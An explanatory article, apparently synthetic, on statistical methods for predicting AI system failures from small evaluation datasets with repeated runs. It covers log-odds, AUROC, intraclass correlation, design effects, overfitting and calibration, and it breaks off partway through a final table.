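# Predicting when AI systems fail from small, repeated evaluation datasets

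## What a failure model is and what it predicts

An evaluation of an AI system usually consists of a list of tasks and a rule for scoring them. The evaluator gives each task to the system and records a success or a failure. Because the same system may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, careful evaluators repeat each task several times, and each attempt is called a *run*. The *system* is the AI model together with its tools, prompts and settings, which the evaluator holds fixed throughout. Evaluators usually report an overall score, but someone about to give the system a task would often rather know how likely it is to fail on that task.

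A *failure model* is a statistical model that gives the probability that a run will fail, using facts available before the outcome is known. Medicine has long used such models. Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues (2013), in *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, define a prognostic model as a formal combination of several predictors that gives a patient's risk of a specific endpoint within some period after a startpoint. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a hypothetical 54-year-old with a traumatic brain injury, whose risk of death or severe disability within six months is 0.59 according to the CRASH model. In an AI evaluation, the run takes the place of the patient, and the endpoint is failure under the scoring rule. The startpoint is the moment of prediction, typically just before the run begins,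 and the period is the evaluator's limit on time or computation.

In an invented example, an evaluator runs one system ten times on each of 60 tasks. Of the 600 runs, 180 fail, a rate of 0.3. Before the runs, the evaluator recorded six facts about each task that might be related to failure: how long a skilled person needs for it, how many tools it requires, how many words its instructions have, how many files it involves, whether it needs internet access, and which of four domains it belongs to. The first five predictors take one coefficient each. Domain takes three, one for each domain's difference from the fourth, which serves as the baseline. This makes eight candidate predictor parameters, called "candidate" because nobody yet knows which of them are related to failure. The outcomes of runs on the same task are also correlated, and the correlation between two such runs, called the intraclass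 correlation, is 0.5.

### Log-odds and logistic regression

A failure model that starts from the average failure rate and adds a fixed amount for each unfavourable feature can produce impossible probabilities near the ends of the scale. If internet access adds 0.2 to the probability of failure, a task at 0.9 rises to 1.1.

Statisticians avoid the problem by converting a probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and taking the natural logarithm. The result, called the *log-odds*, can be any number, positive or negative. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. The failure rate of 0.3 in the constructed example has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and log-odds of −0.85. Logistic regression treats the log-odds as a weighted sum of the predictors and converts the sum back into a probability. Steyerberg and colleagues name logistic regression as one of the two methods that medical modellers use most, and as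 the usual one for yes-or-no outcomes over a short term.

Suppose, with only two of the predictors, that the fitted equation were

log-odds of failure = −2.0 + 0.5 × L + 0.2 × T

where L counts how many times the human working time has doubled from a base of 15 minutes, and T is the number of tools. A two-hour task is three doublings from the base. If it needs four tools, its log-odds are −2.0 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and the probability of failure is 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 0.57. A four-hour task with the same tools has log-odds of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. Each doubling multiplies the odds by e^0.5, about 1.65, but what that does to the probability depends on where the task started. For a 15-minute task with no tools, one doubling raises the risk only from 0.12 to 0.18.

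Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The standard calculation multiplies the probabilities of all 600 outcomes, which treats the runs as independent. That is a strong assumption when each task accounts for ten of the runs.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, predicts whether a system will succeed at a task from only one variable, how long skilled humans took to complete it. The log-odds of success are β × (log h − log t), where t is the human time, and h and β are fitted separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the system has an even chance of success, so METR calls h the system's 50% time horizon. Reversing the sign gives the log-odds of failure.

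The straight line in this equation is an assumption that more data can test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the relation on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and allowed it to curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose close to linearly elsewhere. A system's horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An evaluator with one system's results on only 60 tasks would have trouble telling this curve from noise.

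### Averages, causes and checks after the run

A failure model makes predictions about individual runs, whereas an average score with an error bar describes the system as a whole. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation, which the US standards agency released in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that an average may estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider error bar because the test includes only some of those questions, and a different selection could give a different score. Both quantities are still a single number for the whole collection of questions.

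*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an average is little help in predicting the result on a single question. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, and this figure gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest. Equal averages can also hide different patterns of failure. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models scored about 83%. Performance varied more from question to question on the set about reading small tables than on the set about logical fallacies, and repeated answers to the same question were more consistent. Knowing which question is coming would therefore help a forecaster considerably more with the tables.

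A failure model can predict failure without explaining it. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, ran five language models five times each on 607 mathematics problems that experts had written for the purpose. Problems with longer statements had higher failure rates (a rank correlation of 0.28), and so did problems with longer reference solutions (0.32). But the models had no access to the reference solutions, so solution length cannot have caused any failure. Longer solutions presumably go with harder mathematics, and their length is still a legitimate predictor if someone has written the solution before the run. Cabrera and colleagues call their associations "descriptive rather than causal", and the same description fits most coefficients in a failure model.

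A failure model may show that tasks with many tools fail more often, but this doesn't give evaluators grounds to expect that removing tools would reduce failures, since the tasks with many tools may be harder for other reasons. To find out, the evaluator would have to change the tools while keeping the tasks the same.

A failure model makes its prediction before the system finishes its work, unlike a check on the finished answer. Medicine makes the same distinction between prognosis and diagnosis. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a reporting guideline, treats diagnosis as the probability that a condition is present now and prognosis as the probability that an event will happen within a certain period. A program that estimates whether a system's finished answer is wrong is diagnostic. It may be very accurate and worth having,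 but it can't save the time and money the run has already used or prevent any damage done along the way.

A failure model can accidentally use information from after the moment of prediction, often the total length of a run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a checkpoint set at a fraction of the run, such as its halfway point, depends on the final length, which is unknown during the run. The paper instead places checkpoints after a fixed number of turns. A prediction made during a run is legitimate as long as it uses only what has happened up to that point.

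### Three prediction targets

"Will the next run fail?" may refer to another run of a task the system has already attempted, a run of a new task, or a run of a new system. Each prediction requires different information, and a model's accuracy on one is weak evidence of its accuracy on the others.

The usual measure for comparing how well failure models rank runs is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking scores 1.

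One of the simplest failure models is a table of how often each task has failed so far. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried this on 80,036 runs of coding tasks by three versions of the Llama 3 language model. They predicted whether each run would fail from the failure rate of the same model's other runs of the same task, and the AUROC was 0.945. The table therefore works very well for further runs of tested tasks, but it can't distinguish between new tasks, because they have no entries. The evaluator can only assign them all the overall failure rate, and any constant prediction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The researchers also fitted a predictor that can be applied to new tasks, using the words of the problem description and the name of the software project. On tasks left out of the fitting, its AUROC was 0.598, and 0.616 on a second collection with a single AI model.

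Even for tested tasks, the figure of 0.945 should be read with care, because scores that only separate hard tasks from easy ones can produce a high AUROC. The same researchers describe two tasks from Django, a web framework, each with ten runs by one system. The system solved the first task nine times and the second only once. Suppose every run of the first task is given a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9. There are ten failed runs and ten successful ones, which makes 100 pairs of a failure and a success. In 81 pairs, the failure belongs to the hard task and the success to the easy one, so the ranking is right. In 18 pairs, both runs belong to the same task and tie, which counts for 9. In the remaining pair, the failure belongs to the easy task and the success to the hard one, so the ranking is wrong. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the scores contain no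 information about which run of a given task will fail.

How much that gap matters depends on how much outcomes vary between runs of the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) divides up the variation across repeated runs of two Llama models on 522 coding problems. Problem difficulty accounted for 53% of it, differences between runs for 42%, and particular models suiting particular problems for 4.6%. The study covered only two older models, so the shares may well differ for current systems. If they are roughly right, task features can account for only about half of the variation in outcomes, however well the evaluator measures them.

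*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison for new tasks and new systems. It starts from item response theory, the method behind many standardised school tests, which gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty β and takes θ − β as the log-odds of success. Both numbers come from past results, so a new task has no β and a new system has no θ. Ge and colleagues estimate a new task's β from 15 ratings that a language model gives the task after reading its description, tests, reference solution and surrounding code. They estimate a new system's θ by adding separate abilities for the language model and the *scaffold*, the software that connects the model to its tools.

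| New element | Benchmark | Past averages only | With predictors | Fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| Systems | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The entries are AUROCs. The last column is a ceiling rather than a forecast, because the fitting data included the results being predicted. The surprisingly high figure for new systems applies only to new combinations of a language model and a scaffold that each already appeared in the data. Ge and colleagues say their method cannot handle a language model it has no results for. An evaluator with data from only one system, as in the constructed example, is in a worse position, because nothing in the 600 runs indicates how a second system would differ.

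The 0.840 for new tasks also seems inconsistent with the 0.6 that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues obtained. Part of the difference is probably in the predictors, because the ratings draw on reference solutions and tests, which a benchmark designer has and an ordinary user does not. With the problem description alone, Ge and colleagues reach 0.786. Another part comes from pooling many systems of unequal ability. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows that assigning the same difficulty to every task in a collection of 17 benchmarks still gives an AUROC of 0.715, because strong systems succeed more often than weak ones. Within a benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual task difficulty was 0.399 for new tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.225 for benchmarks left out entirely. An evaluator with a single system cannot benefit from differences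 in ability between systems, and should expect results closer to the lower figures.

### Why the data are small

More data would help here, but runs are expensive. Ge and colleagues estimate that evaluating one system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, costs an average of $350 to $500, so ten passes would cost several thousand dollars. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten runs on each of 100 tasks, at a representative 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per run, use about 100 million input tokens. Their own collection is large but averages only 1.2 runs for each pair of system and task.

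Tasks are also scarce, and spending more on computing does not produce them. Each of Cabrera and colleagues' 607 problems needed one expert to write it, with a full solution, and another to review it. Failures can be scarce as well. The constructed example has a generous 180 failures in 600 runs. If the system had failed in 2% of runs, there would have been only about 12, which is very little evidence of what failures have in common. Better systems produce even fewer failures to learn from, and the failures people most want to foresee are often the rare ones.

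Medical researchers have the same trouble, since patients are hard to recruit and most do not have the complication under study. Some have built models anyway. *Predictive Models of Morbidity and Mortality in Gynaecological Cancer Surgery*, a systematic review, lists one model with 49 predictors built on 40 patients with serious complications, and another with two predictors built on eight events. Riley and colleagues judge the vast majority of published clinical models unfit for use, partly because of small samples, and cite a review that found 545 of 606 Covid-19 prognostic models at high risk of bias. They also ran a simulation in which the candidate predictors were one real predictor and ten variables of pure noise. When the samples were small, the predicted risk for the same person often ranged over nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1, depending on which sample the model was built on.

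This record is the reason to borrow from medicine. Medical statisticians have spent decades studying overfitting, the fitting of a model to the noise in its own data. They have worked out how many events a model needs, how to limit the size of its coefficients and how to test it without overstating its accuracy. Most of that carries over to AI evaluations with little change. The main difference is that a researcher observes only once whether a patient dies within six months, whereas an evaluator can run the same task ten times. In the constructed example, this turns 60 tasks into 600 rows of data. But all eight predictor parameters describe the task, so the ten rows for each task have identical predictor values, and the 600 rows contain at most 60 different sets of values.

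## How much information repeated runs contain

If the evaluator in the constructed example chose 60 new tasks of the same kind and again ran each ten times, the overall failure rate would probably not be exactly 0.3 again. The new tasks might be harder or easier, and even on equally hard tasks the number of failures would vary by chance. The less the rate would vary between such repetitions, the more information the 600 runs contain. Running the same tasks more times reduces the variation due to chance, but not the variation due to the choice of tasks.

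### Task differences and luck

Each task has a failure rate p, the share of runs that would fail if the system attempted the task endlessly. Across tasks, these rates have mean μ and variance τ², the between-task variance. On a task with rate p, the outcome of a single run (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) has variance p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over all tasks is the within-task variance, w.

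According to the law of total variance, the variance of an outcome equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means. For one run of a randomly chosen task, this gives

μ(1 − μ) = w + τ²

In the constructed example, the left side is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Half of this variance, 0.105, is between tasks and the other half is within them.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, extend the calculation to an average over many runs. With m runs per task, luck adds w/m to the variance of each task's observed failure rate. Averaging over n independently chosen tasks then divides everything by n:

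variance of the mean failure rate = τ²/n + w/(nm)

The number of runs per task affects only the luck term. In the constructed example, the between-task term is 0.105/60 = 0.00175 and the luck term is 0.105/600 = 0.000175. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.044. Running each task thousands more times would remove nearly all the luck but only reduce the standard error to 0.042, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 0.031.

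An evaluator who treats all 600 runs as independent would take the square root of 0.21/600 instead and get a standard error of 0.019. The 95% interval for the failure rate would then run from about 0.26 to 0.34, when it should run from 0.21 to 0.39.

This analysis assumes that the evaluator wants to estimate accuracy on new tasks, which NIST calls generalized accuracy and distinguishes from accuracy on a fixed set of questions. If only these 60 tasks matter, the between-task term drops out and the standard error is 0.013. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.019, which is too large for the fixed set and much too small for new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

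### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Two runs of the same task resemble each other because they share the task's failure rate. Their covariance is τ², and each has variance τ² + w, so the correlation between them is

ρ = τ²/(τ² + w)

This is the intraclass correlation, which is also the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, here 0.105/0.21 = 0.5. A second run of a task fails with probability 0.65 if the first run failed and 0.15 if it succeeded.

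Rewriting the variance of the mean in terms of ρ gives

variance of the mean failure rate = [μ(1 − μ)/(nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in the left-hand brackets is the variance for nm independent runs. The factor beside it, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the constructed example, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 600 runs contain about as much information as 109 independent runs. The 180 failures are likewise equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and sample-size criteria depend heavily on the number of failures.

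When the correlation is 0, all tasks are equally hard, the design effect is 1, and the 600 runs count in full. When it is 1, each task either always fails or always succeeds. The design effect is then 10, so the 600 runs are worth only 60, because nine of every ten repeat a known result. For correlations in between, the effective sample size per task approaches 1/ρ as m grows. If the correlation is 0.5, this limit is two, so 60 tasks can never be worth more than 120 independent runs.

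Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count more strictly, treating 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units for any claim about new people. By that count, the constructed example has 60 units. The figure of 109 is higher because ten runs measure a task's failure rate better than one run does. The runs give as much precision as 109 independent runs would, but they aren't 109 separate pieces of evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes putting an effective sample size into formulas for independent successes and failures as a "first-order heuristic". For a fitted failure model, 109 may be somewhat pessimistic, because predictors that explain why some tasks are harder reduce the correlation that remains between runs.

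Medical statisticians also calculate an effective sample size for a single prediction. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the number of patients with identical predictor values whose average outcome would be as precise as the model's prediction. In the paper's sample of 1,214 heart-attack patients, only 28 had arrived in shock. A logistic model used age and shock to predict death within 30 days, and its predictions for these 28 patients had effective sample sizes between 22 and 56. A failure model's prediction for an unusual task can likewise depend on very few similar tasks, even if the effective sample size for the overall failure rate is large.

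### Estimating the correlation

Evaluators have to estimate τ² and w from the runs. The variance of the observed failure rates overestimates τ² because it includes chance variation among runs of the same task. In the constructed example, τ² is 0.105, but the expected variance of the observed rates is 0.105 + 0.105/10 = 0.1155. The evaluator can estimate w from the disagreement among runs of each task, divide it by the number of runs per task, and subtract the result from the variance of the observed rates. A rough estimate of the correlation is still useful. The 600 runs would contain as much information as 130 independent runs if the correlation were 0.4, and as much as 94 if it were 0.6.

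*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlation for several AI models on two benchmarks. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, whose tasks require several steps and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding facts across several documents. With 60 tasks and ten runs each, the lowest and highest GAIA values would give effective sample sizes of about 161 and 75. The value of 0.5 in the constructed example is therefore realistic, and it is also close to the 53% of variation that Shi and Assunção attribute to problem difficulty.

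Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high correlation between repeated runs of the same task desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently. That is good for users, but the evaluator learns less from each repetition. The correlation also depends on the choice of tasks. Adding very easy and very hard tasks raises it even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

The amount of information in repeated runs also depends on how the analyst groups them. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.394 for scores on three tasks, after removing differences between the tasks' averages. The researchers removed these differences because they were comparing groups of runs within each task, and differences between tasks would have inflated the correlation.

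### Analyses that ignore the tasks

Milletarì and Kundu used a simulation to show what happens when an analysis ignores which task each run came from. They drew success rates for 20 tasks uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each task. The mean success rate was 0.4825 whether they kept the tasks separate or pooled all 400 runs. The standard error was 0.073 with the tasks kept separate but 0.025 with pooling, which is too small by a factor of 2.93. The design effect implies nearly the same factor. Uniformly distributed success rates have an intraclass correlation of one third, so the design effect is 7.33 and its square root is 2.71. The pooled standard error kept shrinking as they increased the runs to 100 per task, even though there were still only 20 tasks.

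Pooling leaves the mean unchanged only if every task has the same number of runs. Suppose 30 tasks fail 10% of the time and get five runs each, while 30 others fail 50% of the time and get 15 runs each. The mean failure rate across tasks is 30%, but the pooled rate is 40%. Rerunning tasks because they failed is likely to create this kind of imbalance.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared four ways of calculating uncertainty on question-answering benchmarks and an agentic one: ordinary confidence intervals, resampling single items, resampling whole clusters, and a hierarchical Bayesian regression, which models the variation at each level of the data. Methods that ignored the data's hierarchical structure gave biased estimates and could show differences between models that weren't there. Resampling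 whole clusters respects the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the regression's estimate of how much reasoning helped was four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

This favours the regression for small evaluations, where an evaluator has few tasks to resample. But stable estimates can still be wrong, and nobody knows the true values on a real agentic benchmark. The more basic mistake of overlooking the nested structure of evaluation data remains common, according to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute.

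### More tasks or more runs

If adding tasks took no money or effort, an evaluator should spread a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible. The designs below all use 600 runs and assume the failure rate and correlation from the constructed example.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 15.5 | 39 | 0.074 |
| 60 | 10 | 5.5 | 109 | 0.044 |
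| 120 | 5 | 3 | 200 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 3 | 2 | 300 | 0.026 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 0.019 |

In practice someone has to write the tasks. If a new task costs C and a run costs c, the number of runs per task that gives the most precision for the money is

m = √[(C/c) × (w/τ²)]

At a correlation of 0.5, w equals τ² and the best number of runs per task is √(C/c). Ge and colleagues' costs for SWE-bench Verified work out to about a dollar per run. If writing a task costs $100 (an invented figure, probably low for expert work), the best number is ten. Writing 60 tasks and running each ten times would then cost $6,600 and be worth 109 independent runs. The same money would buy only 64 tasks with three runs each, worth 96 independent runs. So the 60-task design isn't necessarily bad, though an evaluator who already has unused tasks would do much better to use them.

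*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code evaluation, uses a simple cost model and warns that real costs vary across problems, models and infrastructure. It recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem. With a budget of 600 runs, running each task once would give the most precise average, but the evaluator could not tell a task that always fails from one that failed by chance. The study considers the ability to make this distinction the main benefit of repetition for the tasks it covers, but leaves open whether the same holds when the model's output is more random. Extra runs are also useful for predicting further runs of the same tasks.

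Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. With 30 tasks, a failure rate of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, no number of runs would bring the standard error below 0.059, so the estimate of the failure rate would be poor. The guide's reason for starting small is that early changes to an agent have large, easily noticed effects. Developers also benefit from testing the old and new versions on the same tasks.

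### Predictors that vary between runs of one task

A prompt setting can vary between runs of the same task, unlike the eight predictor parameters in the constructed example. The evaluator might use one setting in five runs of each task and a second setting in the other five, so that the task's difficulty cancels out when the two are compared. If the setting changes the failure rate by about the same amount on every task, the only remaining error comes from chance variation between runs. The variance of the difference in failure rates is then 2 × 0.105/300 = 0.0007, and the standard error is 0.026.

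If the evaluator instead used one setting for all runs of 30 tasks and the other for all runs of the remaining 30, differences in task difficulty would no longer cancel out, and the standard error would be 0.088, more than three times as large. Even 600 fully independent runs, half with each setting, would have a standard error of 0.037. The within-task comparison is more precise because runs of the same task are correlated. Its design effect is 1 − ρ, or 0.5, so the 600 runs give the same precision as 1,200 independent runs.

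A setting that helps on some tasks and harms on others is harder to assess, because the differences vary from task to task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI edits to large files of R code, accounts for this by applying the design effect to the paired differences. Here ρ is the share of the variance in the differences that lies between tasks. When ρ is near zero, each extra pair of runs adds almost as much information as an independent observation, but when ρ is high, the evaluator needs more tasks.

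Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen language model with a version of it that had further training. On 104 booking tasks, their success rates were 0.534 and 0.627, with standard errors of 0.033 and 0.035. If the two samples were independent, the difference of 0.093 would have a standard error of 0.048. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the reported standard error of the difference is only 0.011. However, the new version did better on 62 tasks and worse on 24, so predicting the improvement on new tasks also requires allowing for how much the improvement varies between tasks.

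### Runs that share more than a task

The design effect is based on the assumption that runs of one task are correlated only because they share the task's failure rate. Once that rate is known, the result of one run does not help predict the next. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. Milletarì and Kundu make this assumption and leave dependent runs to future work.

Cached outputs most clearly violate the assumption that repeated runs of the same task are independent. If the provider of a language model stores an answer and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, ten runs may contain one answer and nine copies of it. The estimated correlation between runs will be close to 1, so the evaluator will correctly conclude that the repetitions added little information about new tasks. But the evaluator may also conclude that the system is perfectly consistent, and make overconfident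 predictions for the tested tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* lists caching and changes in the provider's service among the threats to its results. Its checks could detect effects tied to the numbering of the runs, but not gradual drift.

Runs can also share an environment. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of work by Anthropic, describes tests of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources. Scores with the most and the fewest resources differed by 6 percentage points. An evaluator who uses a single allocation throughout gives every run the same advantage or disadvantage, so adding runs or tasks will not average it out. In the constructed example, a shift of this size would exceed the standard error of 4.4 points.

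A faulty grader or task description can make all runs of one task fail together. In an example from Anthropic, the task description doesn't specify where to save a script, but the grader looks for it in one particular place. According to Anthropic's guide, a task is usually broken if a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at it. The variance formula counts such a fault as a difference between tasks, so the effective sample size is still correct. However, the failure model may learn to predict failure on the broken tasks, which would make them look hard.

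Repeating the grading helps little when a language model does it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined ten ratings per item from each of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The ten ratings contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the combination. Even for the combination with the least correlated ratings, an unlimited number would contain only as much information as 1.99 independent ones.

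Tasks may also be related to one another. Red-team evaluations, which try to provoke harmful behaviour, often generate many prompts from a few templates, so *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the design effect to whole families of prompts. It also discusses Anthropic's test of Claude 2 on 328 prompts with five responses each, 1,640 in all. Anthropic reported a harmful result for four prompts and said that the problem appeared in about half of the responses to one of them. A user would want to know how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which can't be worked out from the count of four prompts. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their text and correct for dependence within each group. In the constructed example, the 200 tasks would contain less information than 300 independent runs if many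 of them were variants of the same few problems.

Outcomes can vary more than they would if runs were independent, even after accounting for task difficulty and the agent's general ability. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* found this extra variation on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and Toolathlon, a test of agents. A beta-binomial model, which allows for the extra variation, fitted markedly better. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. The extra variation could come from shared conditions, or from particular agents suiting particular tasks.

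### When more tasks do not improve a ranking

More tasks are the usual remedy for an imprecise failure rate, but they can do surprisingly little for a ranking of language models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks, including nine with 29,923 runs by 54 models. Most of these models had used more than one scaffold. The researchers measured how reliably each benchmark ranks its entrants on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that scores contain only lasting differences between the entrants. For t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of language models is

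A/(A + B/t + D/s + E/(ts))

A is the variance of lasting differences between models. B is the variance from particular models suiting particular tasks, and D is the same for scaffolds. E is all the remaining variance, including luck, which Hardy and colleagues could not separate from the rest of E because few combinations had repeated runs.

Adding tasks shrinks the terms with B and E but does not change D/s. If A and D are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks it has. With five scaffolds the limit is 0.83. Adding runs of the same task also raises reliability only up to a limit, because extra runs do not reduce the differences between tasks.

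The nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. Their reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability was higher, between 0.935 and 0.994, when Hardy and colleagues ranked complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, because how well the scaffold happens to suit the model is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

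For ranking models across many kinds of agentic work, the researchers recommend spreading tasks over several benchmarks, which they project would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 with the same number of tasks. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and reach a reliability of about 0.71. The researchers also checked their estimates of model ability against results on four outside benchmarks. Rankings based on these estimates had a mean rank correlation of 0.789 with the outside results, compared with 0.463 for rankings by average score. Three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The reliabilities also depend on which models are compared. If the leading models are close in ability, A is small, and even a well-designed benchmark will rank them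 poorly.

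## What overfitting is and how to measure it in repeated data

*Overfitting* means fitting accidental patterns in the data along with the patterns that will recur. Among the 60 tasks in the constructed example, those with the longest instructions might happen to fail often for reasons unrelated to length. A failure model fitted to the 600 runs would then give instruction length a positive coefficient, which would improve its predictions for these 60 tasks and worsen them for other tasks.

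To measure overfitting, statisticians compare a model's performance on the data used to fit it, the *apparent* performance, with its performance on new data from the same population. The difference is the model's *optimism*. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*, tracked optimism as a dataset grew. They used six measurements, such as creatinine and blood pressure, to predict which intensive-care patients would develop acute kidney injury; 17.3% did. With 100 patients, the apparent AUROC was too high by 0.10 on average. The optimism fell to 0.04 with 300 patients and 0.02 with 900. The constructed example has eight predictor parameters and the equivalent of 109 independent runs, so its optimism is probably closer to the level with 100 patients than with 900.

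### Problems that resemble overfitting

A failure model can make poor predictions without overfitting. One reason is bias, a systematic error that remains however much data the evaluator collects. For example, a model that assumes a straight line cannot fit the plateau in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found. It makes this error on both old and new tasks, so it may have almost no optimism.

The tasks or the system may also change after the evaluator has fitted the model. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reports a pilot on 24 consulting tasks in which 25.8% of new runs passed, compared with 33.8% of earlier runs of the same tasks. Some of that drop may be chance. But if the underlying pass rate fell, a failure model fitted to the earlier runs would predict too few failures, even if it had fitted no noise.

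*Prediction instability* is more closely related to overfitting. A model is unstable if refitting it on another sample of the same kind noticeably changes its predictions for individual cases. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* gives the example of a child with a predicted risk of 0.2. When the researchers refitted the model on resampled data, 95% of the predictions for such a child were between 0.10 and 0.30. They considered this stable enough because the whole range was above their high-risk threshold of 0.08. With a threshold of 0.25, the child's classification would have depended on which sample they used.

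A model can perform well on average and still give unstable predictions for individual cases, because individual errors can cancel out across a population. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* warns that even a good compromise between bias and variance does not ensure stable predictions. In the kidney study, overfitting was acceptably low on average with 1,100 patients, but stable predictions for individuals required about 1,800.

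### Measures of performance

The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it cannot detect probabilities that are too high, too low or too extreme. Evaluators need other measures for that:

- The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and success as 0. Lower is better. If 30% of runs fail, predicting 0.3 every time scores 0.21.
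- *Log loss* is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Predicting 0.3 every time scores 0.611. Confident mistakes are very costly: a failure with a predicted risk of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, whereas its squared error is just under 1.
- *Calibration in the large* compares the average predicted probability with the observed failure rate.
- The *calibration slope* is the coefficient b when the evaluator fits the equation "log-odds of failure = a + b × predicted log-odds" to new outcomes. A slope of 0.5 means that the real differences between runs, in log-odds, are half as large as the model predicted.

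In *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) say that the ideal slope is 1 and that much lower values, such as those below 0.85, can indicate substantial overfitting.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose the evaluator tests a failure model on 60 new tasks with ten runs each, and the model makes only three different predictions.

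| Tasks | Predicted risk | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easiest | 0.00015 | 10 of 200 | 0.05 |
| 20 in the middle | 0.015 | 40 of 200 | 0.20 |
| 20 hardest | 0.865 | 130 of 200 | 0.65 |

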